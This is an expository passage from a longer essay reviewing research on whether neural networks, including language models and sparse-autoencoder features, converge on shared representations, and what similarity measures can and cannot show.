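Perfect alignment in their model is also weak evidence about concepts, because the layers between the first and the last only rotate the representation, without progressing from simple features to abstract ones. The theorem does establish that gradient descent can drive different networks to the same representation without any Hebbian rule. Experiments with deep linear networks confirmed this, but the representations of real models align far less closely.

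### What a trained layer keeps

Realistic networks still show some of the same regularities. In *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024) compared each layer's weights, variation in activity and variation in gradients after training. They proposed that all three become proportional to one another, on both the input and output sides of the layer. Their reasoning resembles that of Koplow and colleagues. Gradient noise expands the representation, weight decay contracts it, and the two must balance at the end of training.

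Where this holds, the directions in which a layer's activity varies most are also those that affect the error most. The layer stops representing input features that don't affect the error, whereas a Hebbian neuron keeps whatever varies most in its inputs, regardless of its effect on the error. The trained weights still look somewhat Hebbian because each layer responds most strongly to the directions in which its inputs vary most. But earlier layers have already reshaped those inputs to suit the task.

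The proposal's predictions held well in the last layers of an image classifier with 11 million parameters, where the correlations between the three quantities passed 0.7 early in training. In a transformer with 100 million parameters, trained on text from the web, activity and gradients matched much better than chance. The match was weaker in the convolutional layers of networks that learned from images without labels, and generally weaker in early layers than in late ones. Ziyin and colleagues expected some failures, because the full set of relations holds only when the weight changes stop fluctuating, which seldom happens under SGD. In the transformer's first two layers, activity and gradients were related by a power law instead of being proportional.

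More weight decay always improved the match within their fully connected networks, but in the linear model it spoils the match between networks that receive different views of the data. A network can therefore have a close internal match without resembling other networks. For example, if one network learns to encode the leaf's greenness and another the lamp's flicker, both may fit the proposal perfectly but have almost nothing in common.

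## The Platonic Representation Hypothesis: measuring whether models converge

Researchers can test directly whether networks converge by giving them the same items and comparing their representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) presents evidence of this kind and proposes that networks with different objectives, different data and even different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things, with the training data corresponding to the shadows.

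According to Quanta Magazine (2026), work on the hypothesis began in early 2023. Researchers saw that larger networks trained on more data became better at many tasks, but they didn't know why. Most earlier work on similarity had compared vision models with one another, and the new language models allowed a wider comparison.

### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes:

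- Many tasks: each task rules out some representations, so fewer will work for a thousand tasks than for ten.
- Large capacity: if one representation is best for the usual training objectives, a larger model is more likely to be able to express it, or something close to it.
- A bias towards simple solutions: networks tend to fit their data in simple ways, and larger ones may do so more strongly, which leaves fewer solutions for them to end up with.

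Training on many tasks can't by itself make models converge, because networks with the same outputs can have very different representations, as Braun and colleagues showed. Huh and colleagues recognise this, and rely on simplicity to exclude needlessly complicated representations. They name weight decay as one source of simplicity, but it is one of the things that prevent perfect convergence in Ziyin and Chuang's linear networks.

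"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also describes an idealised world in which convergence is certain. This world is a sequence of events, each corresponding to exactly one image and one sentence. A model receives two images and has to tell whether they come from nearby moments or from random ones. In the best solution, the similarity of two images is the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than they would by chance, plus a constant. For example, if leaves and bark each appear in 1% of moments, they would occur together by chance in 0.01% of moments. If they occur together in 0.4%, the ratio is 40 and its natural logarithm is about 3.7. Sentences about leaves and bark would occur together just as often, so a model trained on sentences would arrive at the same similarities.

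The argument depends on a one-to-one match between images and sentences, which real captions don't provide. Words can't fully convey a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to see what image could convey a belief in freedom of speech. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem requires less, because two parts of the world can share a natural latent even if each has many details that the other lacks.

The idealised argument seems to work for colour. Huh and colleagues found roughly the same arrangement of colours in language models trained on text, in statistics of which colours occur together in photographs, and in a standard map of human colour perception.

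### Counting shared neighbours

The main measure in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" is the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score. For each item, it compares the k closest items in one representation with the k closest in the other and calculates the share that appears in both lists. The score is the average of these shares, so it runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose one network arranges five living things along a line by kind, with the oak at 0, the pine at 1, the fern at 3, the cat at 7 and the dog at 8. Another arranges them by height, with the fern at 0, the cat at 2, the dog at 3, the oak at 7 and the pine at 8. With k = 2, the lists are:

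| Item | Closest two by kind | Closest two by height | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | pine, fern | pine, dog | 0.5 |
| Pine | oak, fern | oak, dog | 0.5 |
| Fern | pine, oak | cat, dog | 0 |
| Cat | dog, fern | dog, fern | 1 |
| Dog | cat, fern | cat, fern | 1 |

The score is 0.6, only 0.1 above chance. Random lists would score 0.5 on average, because each item has four possible neighbours and each list contains two of them.

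Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that those that performed well on a wide range of tasks had the most similar representations. They then compared vision models with language models, using photographs from Wikipedia and their captions. The score compares each photograph's neighbours in the vision model with its caption's neighbours in the language model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models. Language models that shared more neighbours with a vision model also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

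The highest score was only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between that and 1 is noise or a real difference. Some of the gap probably comes from captions that leave things out. When the researchers had a language model shorten the long, detailed captions for a set of photographs, the scores fell as the captions lost detail.

With 1,024 photographs and ten neighbours each, a score of 0.16 means that an item's two lists share 1.6 neighbours on average, compared with 0.1 by chance. Two models could reach this score by agreeing only on broad categories. Suppose both sorted the items into the same sixteen equal groups, such as churches, birds and maps, and then chose neighbours at random within each group. Each item would have 63 possible neighbours, so the expected score would be 10/63, or about 0.16. With a million photographs, the ten closest items to a church would be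 very similar churches, so a high score would require agreement on much finer distinctions.

A low score doesn't prove that two models hold different information, either, because changing the units can change which items are closest to each other.

### How size inflates the scores

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two representations using all pairs of items instead of only close ones. It subtracts the average item from each representation, measures how similar every two items are, and compares the two resulting tables of similarities. The score is 1 if one table is a scaled copy of the other. Unlike the neighbour score, CKA depends on *how* similar two items are.

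*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that large models can get high similarity scores by chance. One reason is width, the number of neurons in a layer. Suppose the activity in two networks is pure noise. If a layer has many more neurons than there are items, the random patterns for different items are nearly perpendicular, so each item resembles only itself. This happens in both networks, so their tables of similarities match. For two layers of d neurons each, compared on n items, CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, that is 0.2 for 256 neurons and 0.8 for 4,096, although the networks have nothing in common. This chance score is lower if neurons are correlated, as they are in real networks, but it still grows with the ratio of width to sample size.

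The neighbour score hardly has this problem. Whatever the width, two unrelated lists of k neighbours overlap by an average fraction of k/(n − 1), which is about 0.01 when k = 10 and n = 1,024.

The other reason is depth. Researchers rarely know in advance which layers correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. For models with 24 and 32 layers, that is 768 comparisons. If each had a 5% chance of passing a threshold by luck, independently of the rest, at least one would almost certainly pass. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but it still raises the best score for deep models. In a simulation with pure noise, the best CKA score was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

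Their correction uses shuffling:

1. Find the best score over all pairs of layers, with every caption matched to its own photograph.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each goes with a random photograph, using the same shuffle for every layer, and find the best score again. Repeat this many times.
3. Set a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. Rescale the original score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1. Anything below the threshold counts as 0.

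For example, a CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. A neighbour score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes 0.14, so it barely changes.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models and the same kind of Wikipedia data. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For another score, which rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. But a version of CKA that gives most weight to close pairs showed no alignment after the correction, so the models had neighbours in common but not similar distances to them.

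They therefore propose a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on which items are near each other. A correlation of 0.45 is not negligible, but most of the apparent trend in CKA seems to have come from size. The original image–caption result still holds because it relied on shared neighbours. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that Huh and colleagues had themselves reported only a very weak trend with CKA.

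Gröger and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared language models with video models, though the neighbour score rose with language ability only for the two largest video models. The language models in these tests date from 2023 or earlier, so the trend may not continue in current models.

### Relations without distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that this comparison changes two things at once. The neighbour score covers only close items and records which ones they are, while CKA covers all items and measures how similar they are. Models might therefore also agree on global structure if it is measured with a score that leaves out distances.

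To test this, they connected all the items in each representation with a minimum spanning tree, which is the network of links with no loops and the smallest total length. Their score is the share of links that two trees have in common. In the five-item example, arranging the items by kind gives the links oak–pine, pine–fern, fern–cat and cat–dog, and arranging them by height gives fern–cat, cat–dog, dog–oak and oak–pine. Three of the four links match, so the score is 0.75.

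Using the shuffling correction, You and colleagues found significant agreement on both shared neighbours and shared links for all 204 pairs of models. The link score tended to rise with model size. Across the pairs, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968.

This extends the result beyond neighbourhoods, but perhaps less than it seems. The tree always includes the link between each item and its single nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. The two scores therefore partly measure the same thing, which must explain some of their very high correlation.

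Next, You and colleagues took distances into account. They put the distances in each representation on a common scale, and gave a shared neighbour or link less weight if its distance differed between the two. A parameter τ (tau) sets how strict this is. If one distance is 10% longer than the other, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost zero at τ = 0.01. The table shows how much of the average score remained after this weighting.

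| τ | Shared neighbours | Shared links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some of this drop is automatic, because a smaller τ reduces the weight of any mismatch. The figures for τ = 1 are roughly what we would see if the distances typically differed by only 15% to 20%. The advantage of larger models also faded as the requirement became stricter, which is better evidence than the drop itself. Larger models share more relations, but there is much less sign that they are converging on the same distances. At the strictest setting, τ = 0.0001, agreement was still significant for 89.7% of pairs on neighbours but only 40.2% on links. The results were similar for 143 pairs of video and language models.

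### Translating between models without examples

If two models arrange the same texts in nearly the same shape, we should be able to translate between them without being told which points correspond, much as someone could line up two unlabelled maps of the same coastline. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents such a translator, vec2vec, for text-embedding models. These models turn a passage into a list of numbers, often 768, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.

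For each pair of models, the translator received a million embeddings from one model and a million from the other, made from two sets of passages with no overlap. It converts both kinds of embedding into a shared space and then out again into either model's format. Training combines four aims:

- A second network, which learns to tell translated embeddings from genuine ones, should fail to do so. A similar check applies inside the shared space.
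- An embedding that enters the shared space and returns to its own format should come back unchanged.
- So should an embedding that goes to the other model's format and back.
- Two passages should be as similar after translation as before.

Jha and colleagues tested the translator on batches of 8,192 new passages. They counted a translation as correct if it was closer to the target model's own embedding of the same passage than to its embedding of any other passage in the batch. Between models built on different base networks, 82% to 100% of translations were correct, compared with about 0.01% by chance. The average cosine similarity between a translation and its target was between 0.74 and 0.87, so the translations were good enough to identify a passage but far from exact. Embeddings from models built on the same base network matched at least 99% of the time without translation.

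The translations also preserved some meaning. An existing method recovered text from the translated embeddings of company emails, and in up to 80% of cases that text revealed something about the original email.

But success depended heavily on the conditions. The translators had learned from questions and Wikipedia answers. On medical records, their accuracy between models with different base networks ranged from 1% to 60%. Translation into the text embeddings of CLIP, which had learned from captioned images, was correct at most 35% of the time, and never for one model. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. For one pair of models, accuracy was 92% with a million embeddings from the first model, 81% with 50,000 and only 1% with 10,000. Removing either of the last two aims, or the check inside the shared space, reduced accuracy to zero.

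This is stronger evidence of a common structure than a score of 0.16, because the translator has to find the matching points from the shape alone. But the claim it supports is narrower, since Jha and colleagues restrict their hypothesis to networks with the same objective and the same kind of input. The translator can also bend and stretch the space, so its success doesn't show that distances match. And because they trained a separate translator for each pair of models, the experiment doesn't show that all the models share one universal space.

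### Shared attributes

Bangachev and colleagues try to explain why models would share neighbours but not distances. They suggest that a representation is roughly a sum of directions, one for each attribute of the item, plus noise. Each item has only a few attributes from a long list. It has the same attributes in every model, but their directions and strengths vary between models.

Suppose an oak and a pine are both green, tall trees, while a parrot is only green. If the attributes' directions are perpendicular, the similarity of two items is the sum of the squared strengths of the attributes they share. In a model where "tree" has strength 2 and "green" and "tall" have strength 1, the oak's similarity to the pine is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and its similarity to the parrot is 1. In a model where "green" has strength 2 and the others have strength 1, its similarity to the pine is still 6, but its similarity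 to the parrot is 4. The pine is the oak's nearest neighbour in both models, but the parrot is much closer to the oak in the second.

To test the idea, they used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite another network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They compared 30 representations of images and captions. The sparse features usually had more neighbours in common than the original activity did, especially when one model represented images and the other text. Subtracting each model's average representation also raised agreement for every pair, which suggests that each model has its own biases that hide some of what the models share.

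Bangachev and colleagues doubt that the earlier account, based on how often things occur together, can explain convergence in practice. Those frequencies may differ between datasets. Representations have at most about 4,000 dimensions, so they could reproduce a table of similarities between billions of items only if the table were very regular, and the researchers know of no evidence that it is. Many language and vision models also aren't trained with the kind of objective the account assumes.

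Their own account fits the distance results well, but it assumes that the attributes depend only on the item. It doesn't explain why two models should pick out "tree" and "green" instead of some other attributes.

### The same world or the same data?

Models may converge because they learned from the same material. Language models learn from what people write, and vision models mostly learn from what people choose to photograph. If people's concepts shape both, the models could converge on the human record of the world even if the structure of the world itself played no part. Huh and colleagues raise the related worry that researchers like to build systems that resemble humans and that the available hardware favours similar designs.

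Some experiments have varied the training data. In one cited by Huh and colleagues, Lenc and Vedaldi joined the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another through a simple learned connection. The combination worked well even though one network had learned from pictures of objects and the other from pictures of places. Early layers were easier to exchange than late ones, as we would expect if most networks begin with edge detectors. This shows that two networks can learn compatible representations from different pictures. But people had taken and selected both sets of photographs, so the similarity could come from their choices rather than from the world itself.

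More data also seems to bring models closer together. Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with text-embedding models on common English words. Agreement was lower for rarer words, and the shortfall was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, as with ordinary sampling error. The pattern held among words of the same grammatical type and among words that all the models treat as a single unit. Across all 435 pairs of their 30 representations, agreement also tended to be higher when the smaller of the two models' training sets was large. This supports convergence with more data, but toward the way people use words. The same pattern would appear whether or not that usage follows natural divisions in the world.

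In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) separated similarity that models inherit from similarity that they learn. They studied networks that predict how a simulated scene, such as a rope or a maze, will change after an action. Each network took its input from a different vision model, which stayed fixed. After one pass through the training data, the predictors usually shared fewer neighbours than the vision models did. By the tenth pass, the number of shared neighbours had often risen again. The predictors had not generally become more like their own vision models between those passes, so at least part of the increase came from learning to predict the same scenes.

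The result is useful here because the scenes came from simulations instead of text or photographs that people selected. But the fixed vision models had themselves learned from such photographs, and one of them also from text, so the experiment doesn't fully exclude human-selected data. All the predictors also had the same design and learned from the same scenes. They show that a common task on common data can produce agreement, but the experiment doesn't test whether agreement would arise without common data. Predictors that used ResNet, an older kind of vision network, stayed far from the rest instead of converging. Li and colleagues attribute this to the difference in architecture, but these predictors also performed worst in four of the five environments, so their poor performance could also explain it.

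The source of the agreement matters for the natural abstraction hypothesis. If models agree because they were trained on human data, an AI system may still share our concepts, which would help with the pointers problem. But it would have learned them from us, so a system that learned mainly from its own experience might not have them.

### Whether matching structure means matching content

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also raises a philosophical objection to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. It argues that Huh and colleagues identify reality with a probability distribution over events, and that representations can't converge on a distribution because a distribution isn't a representation. This objection seems to be mostly about wording, because in the idealised world the models converge on a particular table of similarities, which the distribution determines.

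Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make a more serious objection. Suppose a network enters a certain state whenever it receives a picture of a dog, and sometimes when it receives one of a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs, which would make the network's response to the horse a mistake, or it might represent "dog or badly lit horse", which would make both responses correct. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and argued that a correlation between a state and its causes can't determine which of these the state represents. Comparing two networks doesn't help, because both could have the same state, with the same neighbours, under either interpretation.

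One influential answer is that what a state represents depends on its function, including how the rest of the system uses it. Landau and Keren argue that learning could give a state such a function even in a system that never evolved. Finding out what a network represents would then require tracing what its states do during a task. Landau and Keren accept that the measurements support a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

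The weaker claim is enough for convergence between machines, but not for the pointers problem. If two networks both place photographs of trees close together, they may both place the neighbour's papier-mâché tree there too. We could not tell from a perfect score whether either network represents it as a tree or as something that only looks like one.

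## Features inside language models: are they the same from one model to the next?

Two models can represent exactly the same similarities between items using different features. Suppose a network represents living things by two numbers, one for how tree-like they are and one for how green. A summer oak is (1, 1), a bare winter oak is (1, 0) and a parrot is (0, 1). A second network has the same arrangement with the axes rotated by 45 degrees, which puts the summer oak at (1.41, 0), the winter oak at (0.71, −0.71) and the parrot at (0.71, 0.71). The distances are the same in both networks, so the neighbour score and CKA would both be 1. But the second network's first number is a blend of tree and green, and its second is the difference between them, so neither number represents "tree" alone.

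Similarity scores can't show whether a network has a feature that represents a concept such as "tree". In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues, who studied image classifiers, proposed that different networks learn analogous features. They called this claim universality, and other researchers have since tested it on language models.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Single neurons in a language model are a poor place to look, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, as Bangachev and colleagues did. The usual procedure, set out in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), goes roughly as follows:

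1. Run a large amount of text through the language model without changing its weights. At each token (a word or part of a word), record one layer's activity as a list of numbers.
2. An encoder turns each list into a strength for every feature in the autoencoder's dictionary. There are many more features than numbers in the list.
3. Force most of the strengths to zero. A "TopK" autoencoder keeps only the k largest, for example 64 out of 16,384. An older type, the ReLU autoencoder, instead adds a penalty for the total strength of all the features.
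4. Each feature also has a direction in the space of the layer's activity. A decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds up the results to rebuild the original list.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the rebuilt list closer to the original.
6. A person or another language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a description of it.

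Step 3 determines which rotation of the axes is used. In the example, suppose the penalty is the sum of the two numbers' sizes, ignoring their signs. The winter oak and the parrot each have a penalty of 1 on the original axes and 1.41 on the rotated ones, while the summer oak has a penalty of 2 on the original axes and 1.41 on the rotated ones. The penalty therefore favours "tree" and "green" unless more than about 41% of items are green trees, in which case it favours the blend. So the features depend partly on how often things occur together in the text.

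To compare two autoencoders trained on the same layer of the same model, researchers can measure the cosine similarity between the features' directions. The order of the features is arbitrary, so researchers use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. Each model has its own space, so directions in two different models can't be compared this way, but researchers can pair the features that tend to be active on the same tokens.

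### Similar spaces and different dictionaries

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired each feature in one language model with the feature in another whose activity correlated best with its own. They then dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs that had no word in common among their five strongest tokens, and cases where several features had the same partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained.

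They then tested whether the paired features were arranged similarly in the two models. One score measures how well linear transformations can align the two sets of directions. It was 0.70 for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, two of Google's language models, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. A second score, which compares the distances between features, was only 0.195, though random pairings scored close to zero. This resembles You and colleagues' finding that whole representations in different models shared relations between items but not distances.

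Groups of related features also matched. In two small Pythia models, 24 emotion features scored 0.83 on the first measure, compared with 0.15 for random pairings. But the match for country features between two Gemma models was not statistically significant.

This is good evidence that the models share some features and the relations between them. But it covers only about a fifth of the feature pairs, those that passed the filters, and one filter required both features in a pair to respond to some of the same words. The method requires the two models to divide text into the same tokens, so Lan and colleagues compared closely related models, such as two versions of Llama. Such models probably learned from similar text.

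In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of a single model, Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. They counted a feature as shared if matching the encoders and matching the decoders both paired it with the same feature in the other autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

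Two dictionaries trained on the Pythia layer from different random seeds shared only 42% of their 32,768 features. For Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, dictionaries of 131,000 features shared 30%. Even when nine seeds were compared on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it.

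Many of the unshared features were interpretable. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words, often in other languages. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activity, but that we shouldn't treat it as a complete list of the features the model uses.

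### Is the disagreement in the models or the tool?

Paulo and Belrose trained all their autoencoders on the same network, so the differences between the autoencoders' features are not evidence of how models differ. They also make the low share of matches across models hard to interpret. If two autoencoders trained on one network share fewer than half their features, a poor match between two networks may only reflect the method.

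In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) investigated where this disagreement comes from. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the seed, and measured how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, which isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42% because Gerasimov and colleagues required only the decoder directions to match. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

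The results depended on the type of autoencoder. JumpReLU, in the last row of the table, learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

| Autoencoder | Features active at once | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
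| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The dictionaries in the last two rows explain the same share of the activity, but the TopK dictionary has three times as many unstable features. Both describe the same network, so this difference must come from the dictionaries.

The unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, while the stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader meanings. The unstable features were also less important. Because they were active less often, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable one, but removing the stable features still worsened both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions much more.

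The remaining instability seems to arise largely because the axes are rotated from one run to the next. Individual unstable features seldom reappeared, but together they occupied nearly the same part of the space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data made from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in directions with no special arrangement, and the other twenty all lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the first eighty almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time because each run found the plane and divided it up differently.

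This reconciles much of the evidence, though it doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises in the same way, as Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge. Two dictionaries can cover the same region of a network's activity with different entries, and there may be no correct set of features to find in such a region.

More data helps only up to a point. In GPT-2, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one designed for 500 million tokens. For one type of dictionary on Gemma-2-2B, an autoencoder trained on only 5 million tokens reconstructed the activity nearly as well as the full version, but just 2% of its features closely matched the full version's. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. An autoencoder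 can therefore become good at reconstructing a network's activity long before its features settle.

Ghosh and colleagues also proved that, under four conditions, two dictionaries will converge on the same features as the data increase. Both must have the same objective, the samples must come to represent the same population, training must come close to the best solution, and all the best solutions must contain the same features. If several ways of dividing a plane into features are equally good, the last condition fails no matter how much data there is.

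The most useful test of universality would be to compare stable features across different models. A feature that reappears in every dictionary for GPT-2 is probably not just an accident of the random seed, but it could still be specific to GPT-2.

### A Hebbian sparse autoencoder

Step 3 in the recipe for an autoencoder resembles the competition between neurons in Hebbian networks. Kurdiukov and Razzhigaev (2025) made this connection explicit in a workshop paper, *Hebbian Sparse Autoencoder*. They trained a sparse autoencoder without gradients on the token embeddings of a small language model. A token embedding is the list of numbers a model first uses to represent a token, before it takes the surrounding text into account. Their winner-take-all rule applies a Hebbian change to the neuron that responds most strongly, while anti-Hebbian changes keep the neurons from all learning the same thing.

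Oja's rule shows why this can work. Suppose an autoencoder encodes and decodes with the same weight vector w, which has length 1, and only one neuron is active. If the neuron's output is y, its reconstruction of the input x is yw, leaving an error of x − yw. Gradient descent on the squared error then changes the weights in proportion to y(x − yw), which is Oja's rule. When several neurons are active, the gradient also depends on the other neurons' reconstructions, so a rule that ignores them only approximates gradient descent.

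Kurdiukov and Razzhigaev similarly conclude that, in their own rule, the Hebbian changes approximately reduce the reconstruction error and the anti-Hebbian changes act like the penalty that keeps features sparse. The neurons became highly selective, but the autoencoder reconstructed the embeddings less accurately than one trained by backpropagation. In the conference listing for *Hebbian Sparse Autoencoder*, they suggest that the reconstruction was worse because the Hebbian version of the penalty is approximate and tuned by hand.

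This result is the most direct link between Hebbian learning and the features that researchers study in language models. It supports the claim that Hebbian rules can extract structure from data, here a language model's embeddings instead of photographs. But gradient descent had already organised those embeddings, and the Hebbian layer only had to recover that structure. The result therefore doesn't show that a brain and a language model would learn the same features from the world. Similar objectives don't guarantee similar features either, since even two autoencoders with identical objectives can learn different ones.

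### How legible are the features?

To test how well a feature's description predicts when the feature is active, Paulo and Belrose gave a language model each description and had it classify 200 passages, 100 that activated the feature and 100 that didn't. The average score was 0.72, where guessing would give about 0.5. A quarter of the descriptions scored below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8, so most are informative but few are precise. Features found with more seeds tended to score higher.

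However, a good score doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the network has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Very few of its features were stable, but some descriptions still scored highly. This is presumably because a random network's activity depends on which words it receives, so a feature can respond to a recognisable set of words by chance.

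The autoencoders in the table also leave about 10% to 17% of the variance in the model's activity unexplained. TopK autoencoders can reduce that share by using more features at once, but then more of the features are unstable.

### The part a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) started from words and looked for the corresponding activity. They mainly studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the model's vocabulary, they calculated how a small change in a layer's activity would affect the model's tendency to produce that token, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts to get one direction per token. Activity patterns that combine a few of these directions make up what they call the J-space, named after the Jacobian, the matrix that records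 the effects.

In the layers where this method worked best, about 25 of the directions were typically active at once. The directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in a layer's activity. Most sparse autoencoder features did not align with them, and the unaligned features mainly represented syntax and other low-level information.

The part of a representation inside the J-space is small but has a large effect on the model's answers. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item in some category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split each item's representation into the part inside the J-space, which held only 6–7% of the variance, and the rest. Replacing only the J-space part with another item's moved that item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the rest did so in 5%, even though the researchers had scaled both changes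 to the same size.

The J-space part also affects reasoning. When a prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the direction for "spider" was active, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with the direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. But other tasks don't depend on the J-space part. In another test, the model read a Spanish passage while the researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model said the passage was in French, but when asked to continue it, still wrote fluent Spanish.

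These results are encouraging for the claim that AI concepts will be legible, because the part that matches words is also the part the model uses for explicit reasoning. Someone who looked only at that part would miss much of what the model does automatically. The rest may be legible too, since people can often describe rules of syntax.

A bigger limitation for the natural abstraction hypothesis is that the method has one direction for each token, and the tokens come from human language. A concept that needs two tokens, such as "prompt injection", appears in pieces, and a concept for which people have no word might not appear in any recognisable form. The experiments show that the model uses many of our concepts, but not how many others it has. Some of the readings made no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether these are noise or concepts they failed to recognise.

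### Good outputs from disordered internals

Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, question the common assumption that representations improve as networks grow. They suggest that gradient descent tends to produce "fractured entangled" representations. In a fractured representation, a single concept is split into several disconnected pieces. For example, a model might have one version of "tree" for gardens and another for timber, so correcting the first would leave the second unchanged. In an entangled representation, functions that should be independent interfere with each other, so a change to "tree" might also affect how the model handles dates.

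Their evidence comes from very small networks that each draw a single picture. Some came from an open-ended evolutionary search, and others learned by gradient descent to draw the same pictures. The outputs matched, but the evolved networks were much better organised inside. This clearly shows that good outputs don't guarantee orderly features, as Braun and colleagues also showed with their elephants. It is much weaker evidence about language models, because a network that draws one picture gains little from reusable parts, whereas a language model has to use "tree" in millions of different sentences.

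Tests of ordinary performance are unlikely to settle the question. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two representations can behave identically on the usual data and differ only when someone intervenes on them. Gurnee and colleagues intervened in this way in another experiment, although they designed it for a different purpose. They replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts asking for the country's capital, language and continent. This single swap changed all the answers, which should not have happened if the model had a separate "France" for each question.

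Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the same type of swap produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. So at least some concepts in a large language model are unified enough for many processes to share. The failures are harder to interpret, because the model may have several disconnected versions of a number, or a single version that doesn't line up with the direction for the word.

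## Comparing networks with human perception and the human brain

Networks could all learn the same features and still divide up the world differently from people. To test this, researchers compare networks with people's similarity judgements and with recordings of brain activity. They also create images that a network responds to as it would to a real photograph, and ask what people see in them. The networks in these studies learned by gradient descent, so the results bear on whether networks resemble us, but not on whether Hebbian learning is the reason.

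### Choosing the odd one out

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and chooses the one least like the other two. Suppose the objects are a summer oak, a bare winter oak and a green parrot. Someone who cares more about kind than colour might give "tree" a strength of 2 and "green" a strength of 1. The summer oak is then (2, 1), the winter oak (2, 0) and the parrot (0, 1). Multiplying matching strengths and adding the results gives a similarity of 4 for the two oaks, 1 for the summer oak and the parrot, and 0 for the winter oak and the parrot, so the parrot is the odd one out. If "green" has a strength of 2 and "tree" 1, the winter oak is the odd one out instead. The choices therefore depend on how strong each concept is, as well as on whether it is present.

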